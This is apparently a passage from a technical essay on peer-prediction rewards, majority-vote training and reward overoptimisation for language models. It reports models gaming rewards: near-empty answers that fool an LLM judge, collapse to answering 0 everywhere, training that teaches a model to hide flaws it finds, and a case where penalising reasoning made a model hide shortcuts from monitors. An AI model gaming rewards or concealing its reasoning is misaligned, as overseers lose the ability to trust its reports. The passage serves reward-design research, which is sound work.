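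Hossain and colleagues had better results from mixing strong and weak models. The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

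Less accurate peers also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose the peer in the running example clears 70% of sound proofs and 50% of flawed ones, instead of 90% and 40%. Under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, an honest reviewer's average payment falls from 8 cents to 3.2 cents, and the payer has to scale up the payments to make reading the proofs worthwhile.

It is better to select models by how their behaviour differs than by developer or size. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for measured diversity with groups of similar capability. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA. It was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 4.3 per 100, but there the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions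 per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right.

A payer needs some cases with known answers to measure shared errors directly, but two models that differ on those cases may still make the same errors on harder ones. Selecting models carefully also can't remove an error that every available model makes. If they all miss the same kind of gap, their reports will agree, and the information score will be as high as if they had checked for it.

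## What happens when agreement becomes the training reward?

The guarantees so far apply to agents that know the payout rule and choose their best response to it, but a language model in training does neither. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

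Training compares only the answers that the model produces. It can't reinforce an honest answer that the model never gave, and it changes nothing when all the answers it compares earn the same reward. A model that always gives the same answer therefore stays as it is, even if honesty would have earned a higher reward. An honest equilibrium helps whoever sets the reward only if training reaches it and stays there.

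*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies when learning leads to honest reporting. It uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards agreement on a shared task and penalizes agreement on unrelated ones. In each round, two learners choose whether to report honestly, swap the two labels, or always report the same label. If each learner tracks what every strategy would have earned so far and comes to rely almost entirely on the best one, either both end up honest or both end up swapping. Honesty earns more reward the more often the other learner is honest, so early success with honesty reinforces it.

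The proof requires each way of agreeing to be more common than each way of disagreeing. The running example fails this condition, because both reviewers report "flaw" on only 8% of proofs, while each kind of disagreement occurs on 12%. The result also depends on the type of learner. The same paper shows that, for any rule that uses a fixed number of past tasks, some learners do as well in the long run as the best single strategy would have, yet never become honest. They instead collude by following a sequence of labels fixed in advance. A language model also has far more than four strategies, including ones based on irrelevant cues that colluders can use.

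### A model that stopped answering

Training can go wrong even when the reward depends on the truth. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and only had to check whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

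Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses on several judges. On one multi-subject question set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, and the most effective one 70.5% of the time. If the judge graded everything else correctly, a model would have to solve more than 70% of the questions to earn the same reward by answering them. GPT-4o accepted the ten responses 10% of the time on average, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Once a model gives the same near-empty response every time, all its attempts at a question should get the same verdict, so there are no differences in reward for it to learn from.

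To fix this, the researchers trained two new judges on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted none of the ten responses on the same questions, even though the added data included none of those responses. Its agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The larger judge still accepted several of the responses 3 to 5% of the time on a second set of questions. These tests used a fixed list of responses, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones.

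### Majority vote as a payment

A developer without reference answers can reward agreement instead of using a judge. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. This is output agreement, with the model's other attempts as the peers.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive where this leads when a question has one correct answer and all the others count as a single wrong one. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly, K the number of attempts (an odd number, to avoid ties) and C the number of correct ones. If the correct answer wins the vote, the average reward is C/K and the standard deviation is √(C(K − C))/K. Applying the GRPO rule to the log odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives a change proportional to

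√(C(K − C)) / K.

If the wrong answer wins the vote, the change has the same size but the opposite sign. A unanimous vote changes nothing.

With three attempts and p = 0.6, the vote goes 2–1 for the correct answer 43.2% of the time and 2–1 against it 28.8% of the time. Each split moves the log odds by 0.47 toward the majority answer, so the average change is 0.144 × 0.47 = +0.068. With p = 0.4, it is −0.068. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of attempts K. Votes with c and K − c correct answers move the log odds equally far in opposite directions, and the first is (p/(1 − p))^(2c − K) times as likely as the second. When c is a majority, this factor is above 1 if p is above one half and below 1 if p is below one half.

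On average, majority-vote training pushes a model's accuracy on a question towards 100% if it starts above 50%, and towards 0% if it starts below. If a model overlooks a subtle gap in 60% of its attempts at a proof, this training pushes it towards overlooking the gap every time.

Majority voting doesn't meet the assumptions of peer prediction, because all the attempts share the model's mistaken beliefs.

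### Zero as the answer to everything

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote of 16 attempts. Its test scores improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question, and since all the attempts agreed, it received the full reward. In both published examples, the model's reasoning contained the correct answer (68.4 grams in one) before it wrote 0.

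This is an uninformative equilibrium reached by training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every maths problem.

The two-answer analysis doesn't explain how the model converged on 0, since 0 can hardly have been its most common answer to most questions at the start. The analysis treats each question separately, but the model uses the same parameters for all of them. When 0 wins the vote on a few questions, the update probably makes 0 a little more likely on the others too, so it wins the vote on more questions.

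Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer when the steps leading to it already point towards it, measured by the probability the model gives each candidate answer at each step. That would penalise a sudden switch to 0 early on. But the model in training computes those probabilities itself, so a model that always ends with 0 would give 0 the highest probability at every step.

In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, reliably gained from majority voting as a reward. Llama 3.2 3B earned steadily higher rewards on maths problems while its test scores fell. Majority voting did help after they trained Llama on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. The benefit disappeared when those problems came with only final solutions, even though the model had seen the same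 mathematical text. They conclude that a model needs to start with reasoning that supports its answers.

### Why wrong votes can still train a model

Majority-vote training often works better than the analysis of single questions predicts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches. Each training step combines the updates from many questions, and at typical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the model in the same direction.

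In the first batch of one run, the vote was wrong on 76 of 256 questions, but to first order the batch's update raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of those 76. The changes from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that don't. If 76 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √76, or nine, times as long as one error, compared with 76 times if they all point the same way.

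Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update from majority votes and the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. After correcting for noise from sampling questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

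They then corrupted correct labels either at random or by a rule based on response length. The table gives the corrected cosine for Qwen3-1.7B, which can slightly exceed 1 because of the correction.

| share of rewards flipped | at random | by response length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When about 30% of the rewards were wrong, random errors didn't change the direction of the update, while errors that followed a rule turned it slightly away from the correct direction. Majority vote behaved like random error here. This requires a model's errors on different questions to be independent, whereas peer prediction requires different agents' errors on the same question to be independent. Copies of one model can make independent errors across questions and still make correlated errors on the same question.

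After 20 steps, training with correct labels had raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 26 percentage points, and training with majority votes had raised it by 24. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels and only to 77.2% with majority votes. Training with majority votes mostly made the model more likely to give, on a single attempt, the answer it would already have chosen by vote.

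These results fit the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw. Their model, which learned to answer 0, trained on 64 questions per step and had gone through its 1,024 questions about 53 times by step 846. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 problems per step for only 20 steps, from a pool of about 29,000. They expect errors to build up when the same questions keep returning, and over nine steps of their own run, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A habit of answering 0 is also an error in the same direction on every question. Wilson and colleagues' run was too short to show whether such a habit would have developed.

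### Which answer a question settles on

When the same questions do return, each one settles on an answer, and luck matters if the contest is close. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the odds. Let g = ln(p₁/p₂) be the initial gap between the two most likely answers, and η the size of a training step. If each answer had its own separate parameter, the second most likely answer would win with a probability of about

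1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the noise in the votes. In one simulated contest, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter of the size would double g/(σ√η) and cut that chance to about 15%. Large steps let a few early votes decide the outcome.

In a real network, changing the probability of one answer also changes the others. When the less likely answers lose votes, one of the two leading answers can become less likely as a result. A formula that ignores this effect matched the outcomes only when Hwang and colleagues multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. They therefore measured how the answers were linked before training began and simulated the competition between them.

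They tested the predictions on 500 ten-option exam questions for each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The score was the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the simulation scored 0.144 on contests between two leading answers, compared with 0.243 for the formula that ignored the links. The simulation also beat a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

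When trained on 64 questions together, the model settled on the answer it initially favoured 68% of the time, compared with 83% when it was trained on each of the same questions alone. The researchers continued training on 1,792 questions after the model had settled on an answer, and its answer did not change on any of them.

It isn't always bad when a model's second most likely answer overtakes its top answer. For 113 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 500 questions, the top answer was wrong and the second was right. But the agreement reward doesn't favour whichever of the two is correct. Hwang and colleagues suggest using the predictions to decide which questions need labels. Their models picked a letter without reasoning, so the chance of the second answer overtaking the top one may differ when a model works through a problem first.

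### Two models as each other's peers

Yang and colleagues change who supplies the label. In Co-RL, two separately trained models answer each question several times, and each earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer. Whether a model becomes more or less accurate then depends only on its peer. If the peer is right more than half the time, the model improves, however accurate it was at the start.

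With two possible answers and equal learning rates, both models provably end up correct if their initial probabilities of being correct add up to more than 1. Suppose one model finds a gap in 70% of its attempts and the other in 40%. These probabilities add up to 1.1, so both models learn to find the gap when trained together, although the second would learn to miss it if trained alone.

The theorem also implies that pairing can make a model worse. If the first model finds the gap in only 55% of its attempts, the two models' rates sum to 0.95 and both learn to miss it, although the first would have learned to find it if trained alone. When one model would succeed alone and the other would fail, pairing makes both succeed or both fail. Pairing helps if the model with the stronger tendency is usually right when the two disagree.

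Rewarding agreement did help in the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models from different developers on competition mathematics, rephrasing the questions for one model in each pair. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

| model | before training | majority vote of its own answers | Co-RL | correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
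| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL beat training on correct labels for all four models. A peer's vote can't contain more information about which answer is correct than the correct label does, so this lead probably comes from differences in how the runs went or in what carried over to other subjects. The comparison with majority voting is more informative. Majority voting collapsed late in training, and the two larger models trained with it ended about 22 points behind their Co-RL versions on MATH-500.

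Qwen2.5-7B improved even when it trained with a weaker peer, Qwen2.5-3B. Its average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%, and it reached 55.8% in a simpler setup that used the 3B model as a teacher.

Co-RL comes closer to the assumptions of peer prediction, because the peer is a different agent that answers separately. Yang and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave the same wrong answer 1.8% of the time on 500 problems, compared with 5.2% for two sets of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. But a chance-corrected measure of how often both models were right or both were wrong was still 0.42, where independent errors would give zero, partly because some problems are harder than others. Across 12 training runs, Co-RL gained more over majority voting when the two models' votes agreed less.

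The reward still depends only on agreement. Two models that both answered 0 to everything would earn the full reward, just as one model does. Using different models makes them less likely to drift to the same constant answer, but the reward does not discourage this.

### Information as a training weight

Peer-Predictive Self-Training (PST), by Feng and colleagues, uses the log ratio from the information scores to weight training examples rather than as a reward. Three small models answer a maths question in turn, each after reading the earlier answers, and the last response counts as the combined answer. For each earlier response, the model that wrote it calculates how much the response raises the log probability of the combined answer. It then trains on its own response with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), where r is that increase. A response that raises the log probability by 3 gets a weight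 of 0.27, and one that lowers it by 3 gets 0.73.

The paper's rationale is that a model that already agrees with the group needs less correction. But training on a response makes that response more likely, so the algorithm, as published, most strongly reinforces the least informative responses. As a payout, this would be the reverse of peer prediction. For these models, the final answer affects only the weight. Only the model that wrote the final answer trains directly on it, and different models take that role because the order changes between rounds of training. Much of the improvement may come from this.

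Five rounds of PST raised the three models' average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on MATH-500 problems with numerical answers and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Feng and colleagues report that neither ordinary self-training nor majority-vote labels account for the gains.

Peer prediction's guarantees don't apply, because the models read one another's answers. If the last model copies a persuasive mistake, the response that introduced it counts as informative about the final answer.

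### What subtracting chance agreement would change

Majority voting and Co-RL both leave out the step that protects Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule from constant answers, which is subtracting the average agreement between answers to different questions. GRPO subtracts an average, but takes it from attempts at the same question.

Suppose 0 wins the vote on a share s of all questions. If the reward is one point for matching the winning answer, a model that always answers 0 gets s points on average, and s approaches 1 as more voters do the same. Subtracting a point whenever the answer matches the winning answer to another, randomly chosen question would reduce the model's average to s − s = 0, whatever the value of s. An honest model would lose little when the questions have many possible answers, because the correct answers to two of them rarely match.

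This rule would remove the reward for the habit, but it wouldn't restore a model that had already collapsed, since all its attempts would still earn the same reward. It also wouldn't help with a misconception that leads to a different wrong answer on each question, because those answers match the vote on their own question but not the votes on other questions. The proof that learners become honest under this rule covers only two labels and four strategies.

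Qiu and colleagues trained a model on a 135M predictor's scores, but the set of answers was fixed, so their experiment can't show whether a peer-prediction payout prevents this kind of collapse.

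## How much do the guarantees protect a reward model under optimisation?

Training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the scorer made a mistake. The effect is easiest to calculate for *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes N outputs and the payer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters.

### The best of 1,000 outputs

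Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of 1,000 scores averages 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score, and the winner's quality averages only 2.29. Selecting directly on quality would give an average of 3.24. The score overstates the improvement, but choosing from more outputs still improves quality on average.

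That changes if large errors are more common. A high score can come from high quality, a large error or both. Normal errors become rare so quickly as they grow that a very high score needs high quality too. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has heavier tails, the winner's average quality levels off and never exceeds 1.41, however many outputs the model writes. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, and the winner's average quality eventually falls back to that of a random output. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these three patterns hold when quality has a lower and an upper limit.

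A single rare exploit can cause a similar fall. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, except that one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score.

| number of outputs (N) | winner's average quality, normal errors only | winner's average quality, with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

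With the exploit, choosing from 1,000 outputs gives a worse result than choosing from 100. A developer who tested the scorer on 100 outputs would have a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that testing a finite set of outputs can't show that quality will keep rising when choosing from more outputs than the set contains.

Errors can also depend on quality. If the score is noisiest for bad outputs, even normally distributed errors can make the highest-scoring output worse than a random choice. In one simulation where quality fell as N grew, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

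Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in 13 real reward models (models trained to predict which outputs people prefer) on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of outputs by score were at least as accurate as the average output. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With Starling-7B, for example, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less likely to be correct than one chosen at random. Failures were rare, but choosing among 32 outputs is a mild test compared with a training run.

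### Reward overoptimisation

Researchers call a fall in true quality under continued optimisation *reward overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold-standard model. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

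R(d) = d(α − β · log d),

where d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The curve rises, peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

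These studies left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible outputs are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

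σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by only about √(2 log n) standard deviations.

The experiments tested the prediction with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach closely followed √(log M), though for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well. The theory implies that the divergence, K, should grow in proportion to log M, so this 500-fold increase in data justifies only about twice as much divergence. The experiments selected or reweighted fixed outputs, so they didn't test a model that keeps producing new ones.

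Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a model close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose an output of the original model has a 1/t² chance of a reward above t, and a new model behaves identically except that one output in 1,000 earns more than 10,000. The average reward rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats because so few outputs changed. The extra reward can come entirely from error, with no gain in quality. The penalty does work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

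Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. When they searched for inputs that fooled Starling-7B, using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. But both models are small and several years old, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

A reward with an upper limit prevents this failure, which favours total variation over the log ratio. But a limit doesn't help with best-of-N, because selection depends only on the order of the scores, and compressing them into a range from 0 to 1 leaves the winner unchanged.

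### The worst error sets the limit

Information scores have errors too. Xu and colleagues showed that manipulation gains at most 2ε on average if the score is within ε of the true information on every text the agent could produce. Whether this protects the payer depends on how ε compares with the reward for honest work. In the running example, an honest label carries 0.028 nats, so it scores at least 0.028 − ε, while a reviewer who doesn't read the proof has no information and can score at most ε. Reading is certain to score higher only if ε is below 0.014. The predictor that started at 50% "sound" instead of 80% gave 0.19 to a sentence anyone could write without reading, so its error was at least 0.19.

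A benchmark usually measures a scorer's average error, but ε is its largest error. Suppose a scorer is exact except on one text, which it scores 1 nat too high and which the model writes once in 1,000 outputs. The average error is 0.001 nats. If the model is then trained with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, its best strategy is to multiply the original probability of each output by e^(score/0.1) and rescale. If all texts deserve the same score, the overrated one gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the others, and its share of the outputs rises from 0.1% to 96%. The average error on the model's outputs is now 0.96 nats, although the scorer hasn't changed.

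Information scores resisted rewording better than judges in the tests, but those tests tried only a few fixed changes, so they give only a lower bound on ε. The log ratio also can't exceed −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the predictor gives the peer's review before seeing the agent's. In the earlier GEM example, the honest review scored 12 and this limit was 300, which leaves a lot of room for error. Total variation can't exceed 1, but Robertson and Koyejo point out that a cap on the score doesn't stop a manipulated report from outranking an honest one.

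### What a sample can certify

A payer might try to avoid the problem by paying only for information that the reports provably share. Robertson and Koyejo prove a ceiling on this, extending a result by McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The theorem is about methods that take N pairs of reports and return a lower bound on their mutual information. The method must be right with probability 1 − δ whatever the distribution of reports, and it may use only how often reports recur in the sample. For any whole number k, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the Shannon information it certifies is at most

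ln(2kN²).

With 1,000 samples and k = 20, that is 17.5 nats. Certifying 30 nats would take about 517,000 samples.

The proof compares the true distribution with a simpler one that produces nearly indistinguishable samples. The simpler distribution keeps the kN² most common pairs of reports, here 20 million, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another 20 million. With at most 40 million possible pairs, its mutual information can't exceed ln 40,000,000, or 17.5 nats. Under either distribution, each of the rarer pairs has a probability of at most one in 20 million, so a sample of 1,000 has at most a 2.5% chance of containing one of them twice. Without a repeat, a method that only counts recurrences can't distinguish the two distributions. Since the method must not certify more than 17.5 nats for the simpler distribution, it can't do so for the true one either.

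The ceiling doesn't matter for two-label reports, which share at most 0.69 nats, but long written reports could reach it. A language model can still give a score of 30 nats, because it uses what it has learned about the words' meanings. The theorem implies only that the sample can't prove such a score correct without further assumptions. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large amounts of information as the difference between two entropies, each measured with a predictive model. They state that this estimate isn't guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. GEM has this form, so a payer who uses it has to trust the predictor.

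For total variation, the same argument gives a ceiling of 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is almost the maximum of 1. But total variation barely distinguishes an informative report from a very informative one. Suppose two reviewers both identify which of m equally likely flaws a proof contains. Their reports share ln m nats of Shannon information and have a total variation of 1 − 1/m. Going from 100 possible flaws to 10,000 doubles the Shannon information from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, but raises total variation only from 0.99 to 0.9999. A training method that rescales rewards, as GRPO does, would magnify the small difference in reward, but it would magnify the scorer's errors just as much.

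### Agents whose aims come from training

Even a perfect score might not make a trained model honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that mechanism design takes an agent's aims as given and arranges the situation so that honesty serves them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people bid what the object is worth to them because the winner receives it. Training instead shapes the aims. A deployed model usually receives no payout for its answers, but users still want them to be honest.

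One paper studies a model that answers questions and earns a reward when an evaluator believes the answer. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, any model that maximises the reward will repeat those mistakes instead of giving its own view. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, it might be wrong in some situation outside training. In that case, an honest model and an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, earn the same rewards in training. A training method that might produce any model with a perfect score could produce either one.

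Peer prediction has a similar weakness. Suppose a strong reviewer in the running example finds a gap of a kind that peers usually miss, and so expects the peer to report "sound" with probability 0.9. A frozen predictor treats the label "flaw" as it always does and lowers its forecast of "sound" from 80% to 60%. Reporting the flaw then earns

0.9 · ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.1 · ln(0.40/0.20) = −0.19

on average, while reporting "sound" earns 0.03. Training would teach a model that recognises such gaps to hide them. The proof that honesty is best doesn't apply, because it assumes that reviewers know nothing relevant beyond the signal they report. If no such gaps occur in training, a model that reports what it found and a model that reports whichever label scores best will behave identically there. They will differ only when a gap of this kind appears, which is when the payer most needs the report.

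Friedl and colleagues show that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Their result assumes that the training method has no preference among models that do perfectly in training, but real methods may well favour some over others. It also covers only feedback on behaviour, so evidence from inside the model could help. Honesty may also remain the best strategy when a model can't predict the mistakes. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that random errors in the reward did little harm, while errors that followed a rule changed the direction of training.

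A recent accident at Google shows how a reward can change what a model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Such a penalty can respond only to what the model writes, so the model can avoid it either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning one. One accident can't show how common this is, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

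### Consequences for reward design

To find out whether a scorer is safe to optimise against, a developer should test it on the highest-scoring outputs of the model in training, and repeat the test as the model changes. Gui and colleagues based a rule for best-of-N on such a test. They checked on half of the data whether the top-scoring outputs were less accurate than average, and chose a smaller N if they were. On the other half, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six problem cases, compared with always choosing from 32 outputs. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller N would help about as well as their measure did, so a developer who already tracks ranking accuracy may not need a new measure. Both measures require outputs with known answers.

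The format of the input needs testing too. When Gui and colleagues showed the reward model Tulu-3 8B the answers to maths problems without the questions, the best N fell from 64 to 4. A change in the chat template, rather than the missing question, may have caused part of this drop.

Developers also need to limit how far they optimise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable outcomes. Their conditions are much more general than a payout for reviews, but they agree with Aouad and colleagues that the limit should depend on how much is known about the objective. For an information score, that means stopping while the scorer is still accurate on what the model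 writes, or retraining the scorer on those outputs before continuing.

Total variation is the better score for training, because its upper limit restricts how much reward any single error can earn. The log ratio better separates good reports from excellent ones, so it is more useful for comparing finished reports whose authors haven't optimised against it. With either score, the reward should leave out the model's private reasoning if whoever gives the reward relies on that reasoning to detect manipulation.

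## What does checking a few cases against the truth add?

Colluding reviewers can copy every statistic of honest labels without reading a proof, but they can't match the truth that way. A payer could have an expert check one proof in twenty, chosen at random, and reward reviewers for agreeing with the expert. For the other nineteen, the payer could use a peer-prediction score or pay a flat fee.

### A bonus for the checked proofs

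Suppose reviewers get the same fee for every proof, plus a bonus B if a spot check shows that their label was correct. In the running example, an honest reviewer is correct on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of proofs, and someone who always writes "sound" is correct on 80%. If reading a proof costs the reviewer 1 and the payer checks 5% of proofs, reading is worthwhile when

0.05 × B × (0.84 − 0.80) ≥ 1,

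so the bonus must be at least 500. The table shows what each strategy earns at that level, leaving out the flat fee.

| strategy | correct labels | average bonus per proof | minus the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| read and report honestly | 84% | 21 | 20 |
| always write "sound" | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| write "flaw" if the submission number ends in 0 or 5 | 68% | 17 | 17 |
| write "flaw" for odd numbers | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |

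Reviewers no longer gain from using the submission number as a shared cue, because they earn nothing for agreeing with a peer and the number is unrelated to the proof. With any bonus above 500, honesty is a reviewer's best strategy whatever the other reviewers do.

But this bonus is wasteful. Reviewers receive 21 on average for work that costs them 1, because most of the money rewards accuracy they could have had without reading. The payer can instead subtract chance agreement, measured by comparing the reviewer's label for one proof with the expert's label for another. On average, honest reviewers then score 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16, while reviewers who always give the same label or follow an irrelevant cue score zero. The required bonus falls to 125 and the average payout to 1, though a reviewer will sometimes owe 125.

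The expert doesn't have to be perfect. If the expert mislabels 5% of proofs at random, the four-point gap in the first scheme shrinks to 3.6 points, and the bonus rises from 500 to about 556.

### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, argue that using peer prediction on the unchecked proofs can backfire, even though it adds a second source of information. The paper later appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* under a title without the phrase "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

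In their model, each agent can either make an effort to observe something informative or observe a cue that takes no effort. In the simplest version, the cue is the same for everyone and unrelated to the truth. The person giving the rewards wants to make as few checks as possible and doesn't mind how much they give out, as when the rewards are grades or points. The reward for a checked report is fixed in advance and large enough that an agent who expected a check would make the effort.

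Let p be the share of cases the payer checks and c the cost of the work. Y is the average reward on a checked case and Z the average reward on an unchecked one. Everyone earns at least as much from honesty as from the cue if

p · (Y_honest − Y_cue) ≥ c + (1 − p) · (Z_cue − Z_honest).

With a flat fee, the last term is zero. If peer prediction rewards agreeing on the cue at least as much as honesty, the last term can't be negative, so peer prediction never requires fewer checks than a flat fee and usually requires more.

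The payer could instead check so often that a single reviewer would start reading even while everyone else reports the cue. This also takes at least as many checks as the flat fee does, because that reviewer gives up the reward for agreeing with the others.

In the running example, suppose the payer uses the 125-point rule on checked proofs and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at 12.5 per point, on the rest. Honest reviewers then earn 0.08 × 12.5 = 1 on each unchecked proof, which covers the cost of reading. Reviewers who coordinate using odd and even numbers as a cue earn 0.50 × 12.5 = 6.25. The payer has to check about 25% of proofs before honest reviewing earns as much as following the cue, and about 28% before one reviewer would abandon the cue while the others follow it. If the payer instead uses a flat fee for unchecked proofs, checking 5% is enough.

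Gao and colleagues show that the condition on the cue holds for every mechanism they knew of that needs no known prior and works with as few as three agents, provided the cue splits cases evenly between the labels. These mechanisms include Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and Witkowski and Parkes's robust serum. They also prove that no such mechanism can always make honesty the most profitable equilibrium. Of any two kinds of signal a mechanism can elicit, the better-paid one may take no effort while the other takes work, and then everyone prefers to report the one that takes no effort.

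In the mixed scheme above, honesty is an equilibrium even without checks. Checks are needed only to make honesty at least as profitable as coordinating, so a payer who is confident that reviewers can't coordinate doesn't need them.

### How many checks a peer mechanism is worth

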